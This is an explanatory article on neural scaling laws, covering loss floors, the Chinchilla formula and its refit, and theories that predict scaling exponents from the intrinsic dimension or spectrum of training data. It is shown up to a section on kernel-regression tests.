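# Predicting which AI capabilities will scale from the statistics of training data

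## What scaling laws are and what it would mean to predict them from data

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a machine-learning model's error to the resources used to train it. Researchers train a series of small models, record how the error falls as the models grow and see more data, and fit a curve to the results. The curves are regular enough that developers extend them to decide how large a model to build and how much data to train it on, but fitting a curve does not explain why it is as steep as it is. Several groups of theorists have looked for the explanation in properties of the training data, such as how often rare words appear or how far back in a text words still help predict the next one. If such a property determined the curve, researchers could measure it in a dataset and forecast how models trained on that data would improve with scale before training them.

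### Tokens, loss and the loss floor

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The penalty at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty is zero if that probability was one, about 0.69 if it was one half, and about 6.9 if it was one in a thousand. The loss is the average of these penalties over text that the model did not see in training.

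No model can reduce the loss on ordinary text to zero, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader. The loss that no amount of scale can remove is the loss floor, and any loss above it is the excess loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) interprets the floor as an estimate of the data's entropy, which is the uncertainty in the text itself, and the excess as an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the true probabilities exactly.

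Nobody observes the floor directly. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates it at about 0.59 bits per byte of text by extrapolating the losses of publicly released models. The best model measured, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.64. The floor is also hard to define. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) points out that natural language has no known generating process from which one could define a true entropy, so in practice the floor is the value obtained from a fit.

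### The standard formula

The form in general use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models and fitted their final losses with

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a_N}} + \frac{B}{D^{a_D}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss floor. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited sample for a limited number of steps. The team used its results to build a 70-billion-parameter model named Chinchilla, and the formula usually goes by that name.

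The constants first published with this formula were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published figure, reading each loss from the colour of a dot, and refitted the formula. They obtained $E$ = 1.82, $a_N$ = 0.35 and $a_D$ = 0.37, compared with the original 1.69, 0.34 and 0.28. The original team confirmed that its fitting procedure had stopped too early. Barkeshli and colleagues later got nearly identical exponents from the same reconstructed points, which checks the calculation but adds no new evidence.

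With the refitted constants, the formula gives Chinchilla itself (a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens) a loss of about 1.97. The floor accounts for 1.82 of this, the model's finite size for 0.08, and its finite data for a little under 0.08. If the fitted floor is right, later models can lower this loss by at most about 0.16, less than a tenth of the total, however much they are scaled.

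How fast that remainder shrinks depends on the exponents. Halving the term $A/N^{a_N}$ means multiplying the number of parameters by $2^{1/a_N}$, which is about 7 for an exponent of 0.35. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported an exponent of 0.076 for language, which gives a factor of about 9,000. Compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training) is roughly $6ND$, so halving both the size term and the data term takes about 49 times the compute under the refit.

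Excess loss plotted against model size on logarithmic axes is a straight line. The exponent determines the line's slope, and the coefficient $A$ determines its height. If $A$ doubled, a developer would need 7 times the parameters to reach the same excess loss at every size, but each further halving of that loss would take the same multiple of parameters as before. Kaplan and colleagues warned that their coefficients depend on the vocabulary and tokenization and so have no fundamental meaning, which is a good reason for theorists to focus on exponents. Coefficients are also hard to estimate precisely. The refitted $B$ is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, while the standard error on $a_D$ is only 0.02. But forecasting an actual loss also requires $A$, $B$ and $E$, and deriving an exponent from data doesn't give any of them.

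The formula describes only training on fresh text. It cannot represent overfitting, where a large model memorises a small dataset and gets worse on anything new. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ from one regime to another.

The formula also adds the two shortfalls as if they were independent, so that an extra billion tokens would help a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on a grid of 404 training runs and found an interaction across the whole grid: more parameters and more data together lower the loss by more than the two separate gains added up. Their Skaling law raises the sum of the two terms to a power $k$:

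$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{a_N}} + \frac{B}{D^{a_D}}\right)^k$$

Setting $k$ = 1 gives back the Chinchilla formula. The extra constant cut the average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 overall, though unevenly. For runs far beyond the fitted range, the error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on Meta's own grid, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other. Under the Skaling law with unlimited data, excess loss falls as a power of model size with exponent $k a_N$, so the exponent a theory must predict depends on which formula the experimenters fitted.

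### Why the early exponents are so much smaller

Studies of transformer language models trained on web text have reported scaling exponents near 0.08 and near 0.35, which predict very different gains from scale. Much of the gap comes from whether the fit includes a loss floor, the level below which the loss cannot fall. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a pure power law, in which the whole loss shrinks toward zero, although they noted that the loss must flatten out before it gets there. Henighan and colleagues also used a pure power law for language, because even the largest models of 2020 gave them no meaningful estimate of the entropy of text, and they got an exponent of 0.070. For images they could estimate a floor, and they found parameter exponents between 0.13 and 0.24. The image exponents describe only the loss above the floor, while the language exponent describes the whole loss, so comparing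 them does not show that image models improve far faster with size than language models do.

The size of the effect follows from the formula. If the loss is $E + A/N^{a_N}$, the slope of total loss on logarithmic axes at any point is $a_N$ times the share of the loss above the floor $E$. With the refitted Chinchilla constants and unlimited data, the excess at one billion parameters is 0.36 out of a total of 2.17, about 16%, so the apparent exponent there is 0.057, although the true one is 0.35. A straight line through the losses at 100 million and one billion parameters has a slope of 0.080, very near the value from 2020. The match is partly luck, since the two teams used different text and Kaplan's team didn't count the parameters in the token-embedding table. But it shows that the two exponents need not conflict.

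Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses with and without a floor for six models from Pythia, a public family of language models. The models were all trained on 300 billion tokens, so only their size varied. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the squared error of the fit almost ten times as large. They report that the exponent can shrink by more than half in other cases.

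| Fit | Loss floor | Parameter exponent $a_N$ | Data exponent $a_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | none | 0.076 | 0.095 |
| Henighan and colleagues, 2020 (language) | none | 0.070 | not fitted |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 (refit) | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

A fit without a floor also predicts losses that are too low when it is extended to larger budgets. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), pure power laws fitted to five compute budgets underestimated the loss at a budget three times larger, as one would expect if the real curve was flattening toward a floor. The researchers kept the pure power law because they had too few budgets to estimate the floor reliably. This is a fair reason, since with only a handful of runs, a high floor with a steep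 exponent can fit about as well as a low floor with a shallow one.

Several theories were first tested against these older numbers. Michaud and colleagues, whose theory treats knowledge as separate pieces that a model learns one at a time, fitted the Pythia losses without a floor. Besiroglu and colleagues list that theory, and one by Bordelon and colleagues, among the studies interested in the original Chinchilla constants, which include a data exponent of 0.28. If a theory of excess loss predicts an exponent of 0.08, that match should count against the theory, because 0.08 is an artefact of the fit.

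### From a statistic to a capability

Forecasting a model's capabilities from its training data takes three steps. First, we predict the scaling exponent from a statistic of the data. Then we use that exponent, together with a floor and coefficients, to predict the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet. Finally, we use that loss to predict the model's success at a task people care about.

Predicting a scaling exponent from a statistic of the data assumes that scaling laws reflect the structure of the data and not the learning algorithm alone. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes this as a leading hypothesis. It adds that the same data can yield different exponents, depending on how one preprocesses them and on whether the network develops new internal features during training or mostly reuses the ones it started with. Scaling laws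 may not require power laws in the data, since transformers trained on random walks over random graphs show scaling laws too.

The step from exponent to loss has the best record in practice. Marin, an open model-building project, registered a forecast in advance for the largest model in its Delphi series, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast drew on runs with 300 times less compute and came within 0.2% of the final loss. But in *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for other curves that fit four published sets of training runs, including the Delphi runs, at least as well as the curve from the standard procedure. When these curves were extended to 300 times the largest compute in each set, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by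 factors of 14 to 146.

Both results can hold because the loss curve is nearly flat at large scale. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, 1% of Chinchilla's total loss is about an eighth of its excess loss above the floor, and reducing the loss by that much takes roughly twice the compute. A forecast with a small percentage error in total loss can therefore leave the compute requirement very uncertain. It is better to judge forecasts on excess loss and account for uncertainty in the floor.

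The last step, predicting capability from loss, needs separate evidence because a task score can stay flat and then climb steeply while the loss falls smoothly. To predict benchmark scores, Marin used a two-step regression rather than the loss curve alone.

At each step a success may be a real prediction or a description fitted afterwards, and three tests help distinguish them. One is whether anyone measured the statistic independently of the models whose behaviour it should explain. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives the data exponent as $a_D = \gamma/(2\beta)$, where $\gamma$ describes how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as more of the preceding text is known, and $\beta$ describes how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. The formula has no further constants to adjust, and it agrees with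 the observed learning curves. The value of $\beta$ comes from correlations counted directly in the text, but $\gamma$ comes from the losses of a trained model, so the prediction is only partly independent of training.

Another test is whether the prediction matched a measurement precise enough to rule out wrong theories. The Chinchilla exponents have standard errors of 0.02, but these understate the uncertainty. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each model size separately, they found data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and the fits shifted with the range of runs they included. The same experiments could therefore seem to support both a theory that predicts 0.4 and one that predicts 0.5.

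The remaining test is whether someone could have made the prediction before the models existed. Marin's forecast of the final loss passes, but it started from smaller models of the same family, so it supports extrapolation without showing whether data statistics would have been enough. A theory published after the exponents are known may still pass if all its inputs were available beforehand. For example, it could use a count of word pairs in an old corpus, but not a constant tuned on the trained models' losses.

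## Predicting exponents from the intrinsic dimension of data

A dataset's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which its points vary locally, and it is usually far smaller than the number of coordinates in the raw data. Photographs of a chair on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but if only the angle of the turntable changes, they lie along a curve and their intrinsic dimension is one. This curve is an example of a manifold, a smooth space that can have any number of dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that the dimension $d$ of the data manifold determines how fast a network's loss falls as the network grows, with a parameter exponent $a_N$ of about $4/d$.

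### Cutting the data into cells

Suppose a model learns a function of $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1. A crude model divides the input space into $N$ equal cubes and stores one constant for each. The cubes have a total volume of one, so each has sides of length $s = N^{-1/d}$. If the function's values at any two points differ by at most an amount proportional to the distance between them, the error inside a cube is at most proportional to $s$, and the squared error is at most proportional to $s^2$, or $N^{-2/d}$.

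A better model fits a linear piece in each cube instead of a constant. The piece follows the function's slope, so the remaining error comes from curvature and is proportional to $s^2$. Squaring it gives

$$\text{excess loss} \propto s^4 = N^{-4/d}$$

Many neural networks use ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged. Such networks compute functions made of linear pieces, so Sharma and Kaplan used the linear version and let $N$ be the number of parameters. A network can have many more pieces than parameters, but it cannot adjust them all independently.

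The same exponent applies to the loss of a language model. When the model's probabilities are close to the true ones, the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows as the square of the error, so it also falls as $s^4$. The total loss approaches the loss floor, so the exponent in this theory describes the excess loss above that floor.

Real data have too many raw coordinates for this argument to give a useful exponent, so Sharma and Kaplan conjectured that the intrinsic dimension $d$ could be used instead. They assumed that a network maps its inputs onto a manifold that keeps only the features relevant to its task, and that extra parameters divide this manifold into smaller cells. Halving the excess loss would then take $2^{d/4}$ times the parameters, which is 2 times for a dimension of 4, 32 times for 20 and about 1,000 times for 40. The theory may also explain why scaling laws hold over such long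 ranges, because when $d$ is large, making the cells even modestly smaller takes several orders of magnitude more parameters.

Cell-counting does not depend on neural networks. *Fast k-means Seeding Under The Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) applies it to k-means clustering, which replaces each data point with the centre of its cluster and so uses one constant per cell. Power laws in the number of clusters fitted well, with $R^2$ of roughly 0.95 or more.

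### Why the formula gives only a minimum

The exponent $4/d$ applies to a function that varies in a generic way in all $d$ directions. If the function is simpler, for example nearly linear over large regions, the loss can fall faster. The prediction is therefore $a_N \geq 4/d$, so $4/a_N$ should be no larger than the dimension $d$.

Data can be simple because they split into independent parts. Suppose the input has two parts with three dimensions each, and the target is a function of one part plus a function of the other. A network can learn each function with its own group of units, so it doesn't have to fill a six-dimensional space with cells. The loss from each part falls as $N^{-4/3}$, and so does the total. If the parts have different dimensions, the loss from the part with the most dimensions falls most slowly and sets the exponent.

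Sharma and Kaplan (2022) tested this rule in *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*. For data made of two three-dimensional parts, $4/a_N$ was 2.46, while the measured dimension of the whole was 5.52. For three such parts, the figures were 2.66 and 7.29. For a three-dimensional part combined with a six-dimensional one, they were 5.76 and 7.86. In each case the exponent followed the dimension of the largest part, as predicted.

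The rule also makes the theory harder to refute. If a dataset's measured dimension is far above $4/a_N$, one can always suppose that the data divide into simpler parts in some hidden way. To forecast an exponent rather than just a lower limit on it, a researcher would have to find those parts before training the models.

### Estimating dimension from neighbours

Sharma and Kaplan estimated dimension mainly with the two-nearest-neighbour method, or TwoNN. For each point, it takes the distance $r_1$ to the nearest other point and the distance $r_2$ to the second nearest, and computes the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$. The volume within a distance $r$ grows as $r^d$. If points are evenly spread over this small region, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second neighbour. The chance that $\mu$ exceeds some value $x$ is therefore $x^{-d}$, so large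 ratios are common in low dimensions and rare in high ones. For $n$ points, the most likely dimension is

$$d = \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}$$

If five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.20, 1.41, 1.83 and 3.16, the natural logarithms of the ratios add up to 2.33. The estimate is then 5/2.33, or about 2.1, which suggests that the points lie on a surface. Ratios of 1.01, 1.02, 1.03, 1.06 and 1.12 would give about 22. In practice, researchers use thousands of points. They prefer neighbour methods to simpler linear ones such as principal component analysis, which assigns three dimensions to the surface of a sphere because the surface curves through three-dimensional space.

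The method becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan tested it on artificial data with known dimensions from 2 to 128 and found that its estimates for the higher dimensions were usually too low, though sometimes too high. The formula relies on the data being evenly spread around each point as far as its second-nearest neighbour, which is plausible only if the neighbours are close. In 20 dimensions, halving the distance to the neighbours takes about a million times as many points. In any sample of realistic size, the neighbours are therefore far away, and the region that contains them often extends past the edge of the data.

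### Artificial tasks and images

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula in a setting where they could control the dimension. They built "teacher" networks with random weights and between 2 and 19 input features, then trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate each teacher. They generated new inputs throughout training so that data never ran out. They then estimated the dimension from the activations (the units' outputs) in each student's last hidden layer.

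The two quantities agreed closely. The best-fitting line was $d = 4.08/a_N$ with cross-entropy loss and $d = 3.9/a_N + 0.71$ with squared error. The constant 4 should depend on the loss. If the loss is the error raised to a power $p$, the exponent should be $2p/d$, and experiments with different powers at a dimension of about 7 confirmed this.

The match was weaker for the number of input features, which the experimenters knew beforehand. That number rose by about 5.6 for each unit of $1/a_N$ instead of the predicted 4, partly because random teachers do not make full use of their inputs. When Sharma and Kaplan selected the most nonlinear teachers from thousands of candidates, the slope fell to 4.61. So even in this favourable setting, the accurate prediction relied on a dimension measured from trained networks.

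They also trained small image classifiers on four standard datasets.

| Dataset | $4/a_N$ | Measured dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 17.83 | 17.04 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10.71 | 11.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10.67 | 9.92 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 5.95 | 9.38 |

Three of the four agree to within about 8%. The evidence is less clean than for the students, because the image networks began to overfit and their losses followed a power law over only a short range. On CIFAR-10, using the training loss instead of the test loss gives 14.19.

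### GPT-2 and the effect of the later exponents

For language, Sharma and Kaplan used the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. They recorded activations at the last token of each of 10,000 text sequences. With Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076, $4/a_N$ is about 53. The measured dimension was at least 90, and TwoNN gave about 143 in the final layer. These values satisfy the inequality but are far from the equality that held for the students. Dimension estimates this high are also unreliable.

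When Sharma and Kaplan took all their points from a single passage of 1,024 tokens, the dimension was only about 7. They concluded that one number may not describe the structure of text. The first attention layer gave estimates between 50 and 80, close to the desired 53, but they did not count this as a success because only the final layer's activations in a transformer capture everything that goes into predicting a single token.

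The comparison looks worse with later exponents. The theory describes excess loss, meaning loss above a floor, but the exponent of 0.076 came from a fit with no floor, and omitting the floor lowers the exponent. The refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 makes $4/a_N$ about 11, compared with about 53 for the older exponent. A dimension of 143 is 2.7 times the older figure and more than 12 times the newer one.

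The inequality still holds for a dimension of 90, but it is too loose to be useful. It guarantees only that the exponent is at least 0.044, at which halving the excess loss would take about six million times as many parameters, compared with about seven times at the observed exponent. The single-passage dimension of 7 requires an exponent of at least 0.57, which is more than anyone observed. Someone with only these measurements could have defended almost any exponent between 0.03 and 0.57.

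*On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) defends the older comparison. It presents $4/d$ as a convincing explanation of the small exponents, and it rejects the Chinchilla exponents as a measure of performance because the floor makes up so much of the loss. But Sharma and Kaplan derived $4/d$ for the excess loss, so $4/d$ has to match the exponent of the excess loss.

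### A theorem for transformers

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, replaced part of the conjecture with proofs. They considered a function on a $d$-dimensional manifold with smoothness $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1. If two inputs are a distance $r$ apart, the function's values there differ by at most a constant times $r^\beta$. They showed how to build a transformer that approximates any such function, and they bounded its error after training on $D$ examples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the squared error is at most

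$$N^{-2\beta/d} + \frac{N}{D}$$

The term $N^{-2\beta/d}$ comes from cutting the manifold into cells with one constant each. The term $N/D$ is the error from estimating $N$ parameters with limited data. When data are plentiful, the cell term dominates and $a_N = 2\beta/d$. To find the data exponent, Havrilla and Liao chose the model size that balances the two terms for each amount of data, which gives $a_D = 2\beta/(2\beta + d)$. With $\beta = 1$ the predictions are

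$$a_N = \frac{2}{d}, \qquad a_D = \frac{2}{2+d}$$

The theorem covers squared error on noiseless targets and assumes that training finds the best-fitting network. Havrilla and Liao left a bound for the cross-entropy loss of language models to future work.

To test the data exponent, they trained 125-million-parameter models on three datasets: OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that imitates GPT-2's training data; the SQL database code in the collection The Stack; and TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories. They varied the amount of data over three orders of magnitude. To estimate each dataset's dimension, they trained a model on the full dataset and applied a maximum-likelihood neighbour method to the model's final-layer embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens).

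The dimension of OpenWebText was 15.56, which predicts a data exponent of 0.114. The observed exponents for the three datasets were between 0.10 and 0.15, each within 0.02 of its predicted value. TinyStories had the lowest dimension and the largest exponent, as the theory requires.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Guessing 0.125 for all three datasets would have been off by at most 0.025. The datasets' order is more informative, but there are only three datasets. The experiments also used only one model size, whereas the formula for $a_D$ assumes that the model grows with the data.

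The loss floor is a more serious problem. Havrilla and Liao's theorem concerns an error that can shrink to zero, but they measured each exponent as the slope of a straight line fitted to the total loss on logarithmic axes. The theorem sets an upper limit on the error and therefore a minimum exponent, yet most of the observed exponents were below the predictions. A floor in the data would explain this, but removing it should make the exponents larger, and the close numerical match disappears. For the theorem to match the refitted Chinchilla data exponent of 0.37, the intrinsic dimension would have to be about 3.4.

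Predictions of the parameter exponents were less accurate. For these, Havrilla and Liao used published results for GPT-2 and for the Pythia models, which were trained on a text collection called The Pile. They describe their predicted exponents as too low, and suggest that undertrained large models and the entropy of text may be responsible. For GPT-2, however, a dimension of 15.56 gives a predicted exponent of 0.13, which is well above the observed 0.076, though well below the Chinchilla value of 0.35.

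Eliminating the dimension $d$ from their two formulas gives a prediction that relates the data exponent directly to the parameter exponent, $a_D = a_N/(1 + a_N)$. For the original Chinchilla parameter exponent of 0.34, the formula gives 0.25, not far from the original data exponent of 0.28. With the refitted constants, it gives 0.26, a poor match for the data exponent of 0.37. The relation also requires the data exponent to be the smaller of the two, but Sharma and Kaplan noted that it was slightly larger in almost all published measurements.

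*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* states that no earlier theory could quantitatively predict the exponents of any modern language model trained on natural text. Havrilla and Liao would presumably disagree, since they report close agreement for the data exponent, but the missing floor supports the first paper's claim.

### Smoothness as a hidden constant

For the same dimension, the formulas of Sharma and Kaplan and of Havrilla and Liao differ by a factor of two because they assume different degrees of smoothness. Linear pieces reach their full accuracy only if the function's slope changes gradually, which corresponds to $\beta = 2$. Havrilla and Liao assumed $\beta = 1$ for language without measuring it, which they list as a limitation.

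The dimension inferred from an exponent depends on the choice of formula. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses $d = 2/a_N$, which gives about 6 for language with the Chinchilla exponent, roughly half the value from Sharma and Kaplan's formula. The paper presents such values as order-of-magnitude estimates. They cannot test the theory, because they are calculated from the exponent it should predict.

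If smoothness is unknown, one could try to fit it to the measured exponents. With a dimension of 15.56, matching the refitted Chinchilla parameter exponent requires a smoothness $\beta$ of about 2.7, while matching the data exponent requires about 4.6. These values disagree, and both are outside the range of Havrilla and Liao's theorem. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for language models that use only some of their parameters on each token. It infers slightly different values of $\beta$ from parameter scaling and from data scaling, and attributes the difference to the two kinds of scaling probing different parts of the error. That explanation may be right, but a smoothness fitted to the exponents cannot help forecast them. Theories based on a dataset's spectrum don't need separate estimates of dimension and smoothness,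 because the two jointly affect how quickly the spectrum's eigenvalues decay.

### Whether the measured dimension belongs to the data

Forecasting exponents from data requires a dimension that stays the same regardless of which model one uses to measure it. Sharma and Kaplan did not claim that their dimension had this property. They defined the manifold by both the dataset and the task, said it might also depend on the model's architecture, and predicted that the best architectures would have the smallest dimensions.

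Results on CIFAR-10 fit that prediction. The paper's own simple networks had a dimension of about 17. More powerful networks in other studies had a dimension of about 8 and an exponent of about 0.5 for the error rate, which matches the formula because 4/0.5 is 8. The formula works in both cases, but the images were the same and the networks differed, so a developer could not have obtained the second exponent from the first network's dimension.

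Measurements for language disagree much more. Sharma and Kaplan found an intrinsic dimension of about 143 for a model with 117 million parameters trained on web text, while Havrilla and Liao found about 16 for a model of nearly the same size trained on similar text. The choice of estimator explains little of this difference, since Sharma and Kaplan also tried a maximum-likelihood method and still got values far above 16. Sampling may matter more. Havrilla and Liao took 32 tokens from each document, so some neighbours probably came from the same passage, and single passages have low dimensions. Nobody has shown which procedure, if either, yields the dimension that governs learning.

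The estimates vary less within a single procedure. For The Pile, Havrilla and Liao obtained a dimension of 15.56 when they measured it with a model of 410 million parameters and 20.02 when they used one of 12.8 billion. Their estimate for OpenWebText rose to 18.68 when they doubled the width of the embeddings. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports values of 15 to 22 for models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. These changes are modest, but the rise from 15.56 to 20.02 lowers the predicted parameter exponent from 0.13 to 0.10.

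An estimate of intrinsic dimension can be stable without describing the data. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) finds that the internal states of language models during reasoning have a dimension of about 20 to 25, regardless of subject or model size. A dimension that barely changes between subjects cannot explain why models improve faster on some subjects than on others.

An estimator can also return a number for data that has no intrinsic dimension. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) examines modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The inputs are discrete and related by symmetry, so their intrinsic dimension is undefined. After small perturbations, the estimators still give a plausible value. Text is also discrete, so a plausible estimate is not evidence that text lies on a smooth manifold.

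Timing is also a problem for forecasting, because Havrilla and Liao took each dimension from a model already trained on the full dataset, which is the far end of the curve they wanted to predict. A dimension from one small model could still help predict larger ones, but it cannot be computed from the text alone.

### A test with the dimension known in advance

In particle physics, the dimension of the data can be known before any training. Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, trained networks to reproduce squared amplitudes, the calculated quantities that determine how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. If a collision produces $n_f$ particles, the outcome has $3n_f - 4$ independent variables: three momentum components for each particle, minus four because energy and momentum are conserved. The targets contain almost no noise, so the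 loss floor is close to zero.

The same cell argument applies to data, because the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks as $D^{-1/d}$, and it gives a data exponent of at least $4/d$. The team studied eleven kinds of collision and varied the number of training examples. The table shows the range of exponents for fully connected networks with at least 10,000 parameters, trained on squared error.

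| Known dimension | Minimum exponent $4/d$ | Measured data exponent $a_D$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.59 to 2.24 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.22 to 1.93 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.93 to 1.03 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 0.77 to 0.79 |

These results support the central idea. Exponents fall as the dimension rises, and TwoNN recovered approximately the right dimensions from the networks' last hidden layers. The exponents are below the minimum only in some two-dimensional cases, where the amplitudes have sharp peaks. Bahl and colleagues suggest that the networks cannot fit accurate linear pieces near these peaks, which would violate an assumption of the derivation.

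The constant 4 is less accurate, since most exponents from five dimensions upward are closer to $8/d$ than to $4/d$. For one eight-dimensional process, Bahl and colleagues trained two small networks, on 100 and 320 examples, in under four minutes of computing time. By extending the line through the two losses, they predicted that a loss of 0.001 would take 17,000 examples, which matched the later measurement. If they had relied on the known dimension and used the minimum exponent of $4/8 = 0.5$, they would have predicted 560,000, more than 30 times too many. No other constant would let the dimension alone determine the exponent, because the exponents of the five-dimensional processes ranged from 1.2 to 1.9.

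## Predicting exponents from the spectrum of data

A dataset's spectrum describes how much the data vary in different directions. Researchers compute it by writing each data point as a list of numbers, subtracting the average point, and building the covariance matrix, whose entry for two coordinates is the average product of their values. The eigenvectors of this matrix are uncorrelated directions in the data, and the eigenvalues, which make up the spectrum, are the variances along them. Suppose each image in a dataset has two pixels, each pixel has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The direction in which both pixels brighten together has an eigenvalue of 1.8, or 90% of the total variance, and the direction in which one brightens as the other darkens has an eigenvalue of 0.2.

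The spectrum lists the eigenvalues in decreasing order. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) plotted spectra for CIFAR-10's small photographs (3,072 numbers each) and for Wikipedia articles, represented by GPT-2's 768-number token embeddings. In both cases, the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power of their rank from about the tenth onward. There is no gap after which the remaining directions could be dismissed as noise, so a model can keep improving by learning more of them.

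### Kernels

Linear regression on raw pixels can only compute weighted sums of pixels, but kernel regression is more flexible. A kernel scores how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, gives 1 for identical inputs and nearly 0 for distant ones. Kernel regression predicts the value at a new input by taking a weighted sum of its similarities to all the training examples, with weights that fit the training values. This is equivalent to linear regression on a long, possibly infinite, list of features computed from each input. These features have their own covariance and spectrum, so the same theory covers both methods.

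The theory also covers some neural networks. If a network's hidden layers are infinitely wide and its initial weights have a suitable scale, training it by gradient descent gives the same predictions as kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel. The kernel's value for two inputs is high if small changes to the network's parameters affect its outputs on both in similar ways. At infinite width, the kernel stays fixed during training, so a researcher can compute its spectrum from the architecture and the inputs before training the network.

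### From the spectrum to the exponent

The calculation needs two exponents. Let $\lambda_k$ be the $k$-th eigenvalue, and let $c_k^2$ be the part of the target's variance that lies along the $k$-th direction. Suppose that

$$\lambda_k \propto k^{-s}, \qquad c_k^2 \propto k^{-t}$$

The exponent $s$ describes the inputs as the kernel represents them, and $t$ describes the task, because it depends on how the target function is spread across the kernel's directions.

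Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived the average error after training on $D$ examples. When the regression fits noiseless data exactly, the share of $c_k^2$ that remains unlearned is, up to a factor common to all directions,

$$\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + D\lambda_k}\right)^2, \qquad \text{where } \kappa \text{ satisfies } \sum_k \frac{D\lambda_k}{\kappa + D\lambda_k} = D$$

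Each term in the sum lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the regression has learned one direction. The terms add up to $D$, so $D$ examples pay for the equivalent of $D$ directions, and those with the largest eigenvalues come first. The regression has almost fully learned the directions with ranks far below $D$ and has learned almost nothing about those with ranks far above it. The excess loss is roughly the target's variance in this unlearned tail:

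$$\text{excess loss} \approx \sum_{k>D} c_k^2 \propto D^{-(t-1)}, \qquad \text{so } a_D = t - 1$$

If $s = 1.5$ and $t = 1.4$, the tail holds about 5.1% of the target's variance after 1,000 examples and about 2.0% after 10,000. The data exponent is 0.4, so halving the excess loss takes 5.7 times as many examples. With $t = 1.1$, the exponent would be 0.1, and halving the excess loss would take about 1,000 times as many.

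The spectrum's own exponent $s$ does not appear in this result, but it matters in two situations. The first is when the target is very smooth. The tail is then so small that the remaining error in the top directions matters more. That error falls as $D^{-2s}$, so the full formula is $a_D = \min(t-1,\, 2s)$. The second is when the regression includes a fixed penalty on large weights. The regression then learns only the directions for which $D\lambda_k$ exceeds the penalty, and there are about $D^{1/s}$ of these. With 10,000 training examples, the regression in the example would learn about 460 directions instead of 10,000, and the data exponent would fall from 0.4 to $0.4/1.5$, or about 0.27. The exponent therefore depends on the training procedure as well as on the data and the task.

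Predicting an exponent from the inputs alone requires an assumption about $t$. Theorists often assume that the target is a random mixture of all the features. Its variance along each direction is then proportional to that direction's eigenvalue, which makes $t = s$ and $a_D = s - 1$. This assumption is convenient because the covariance spectrum is then enough to predict the exponent, but real labels need not satisfy it.

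### Tests on images with fixed kernels

In *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) measured $t$ on real labels. They used kernel regression to tell odd from even digits in MNIST and to separate two groups of five classes in CIFAR-10. The data exponents were about 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Gaussian and Laplace kernels, which fall off differently with distance, gave essentially the same values.

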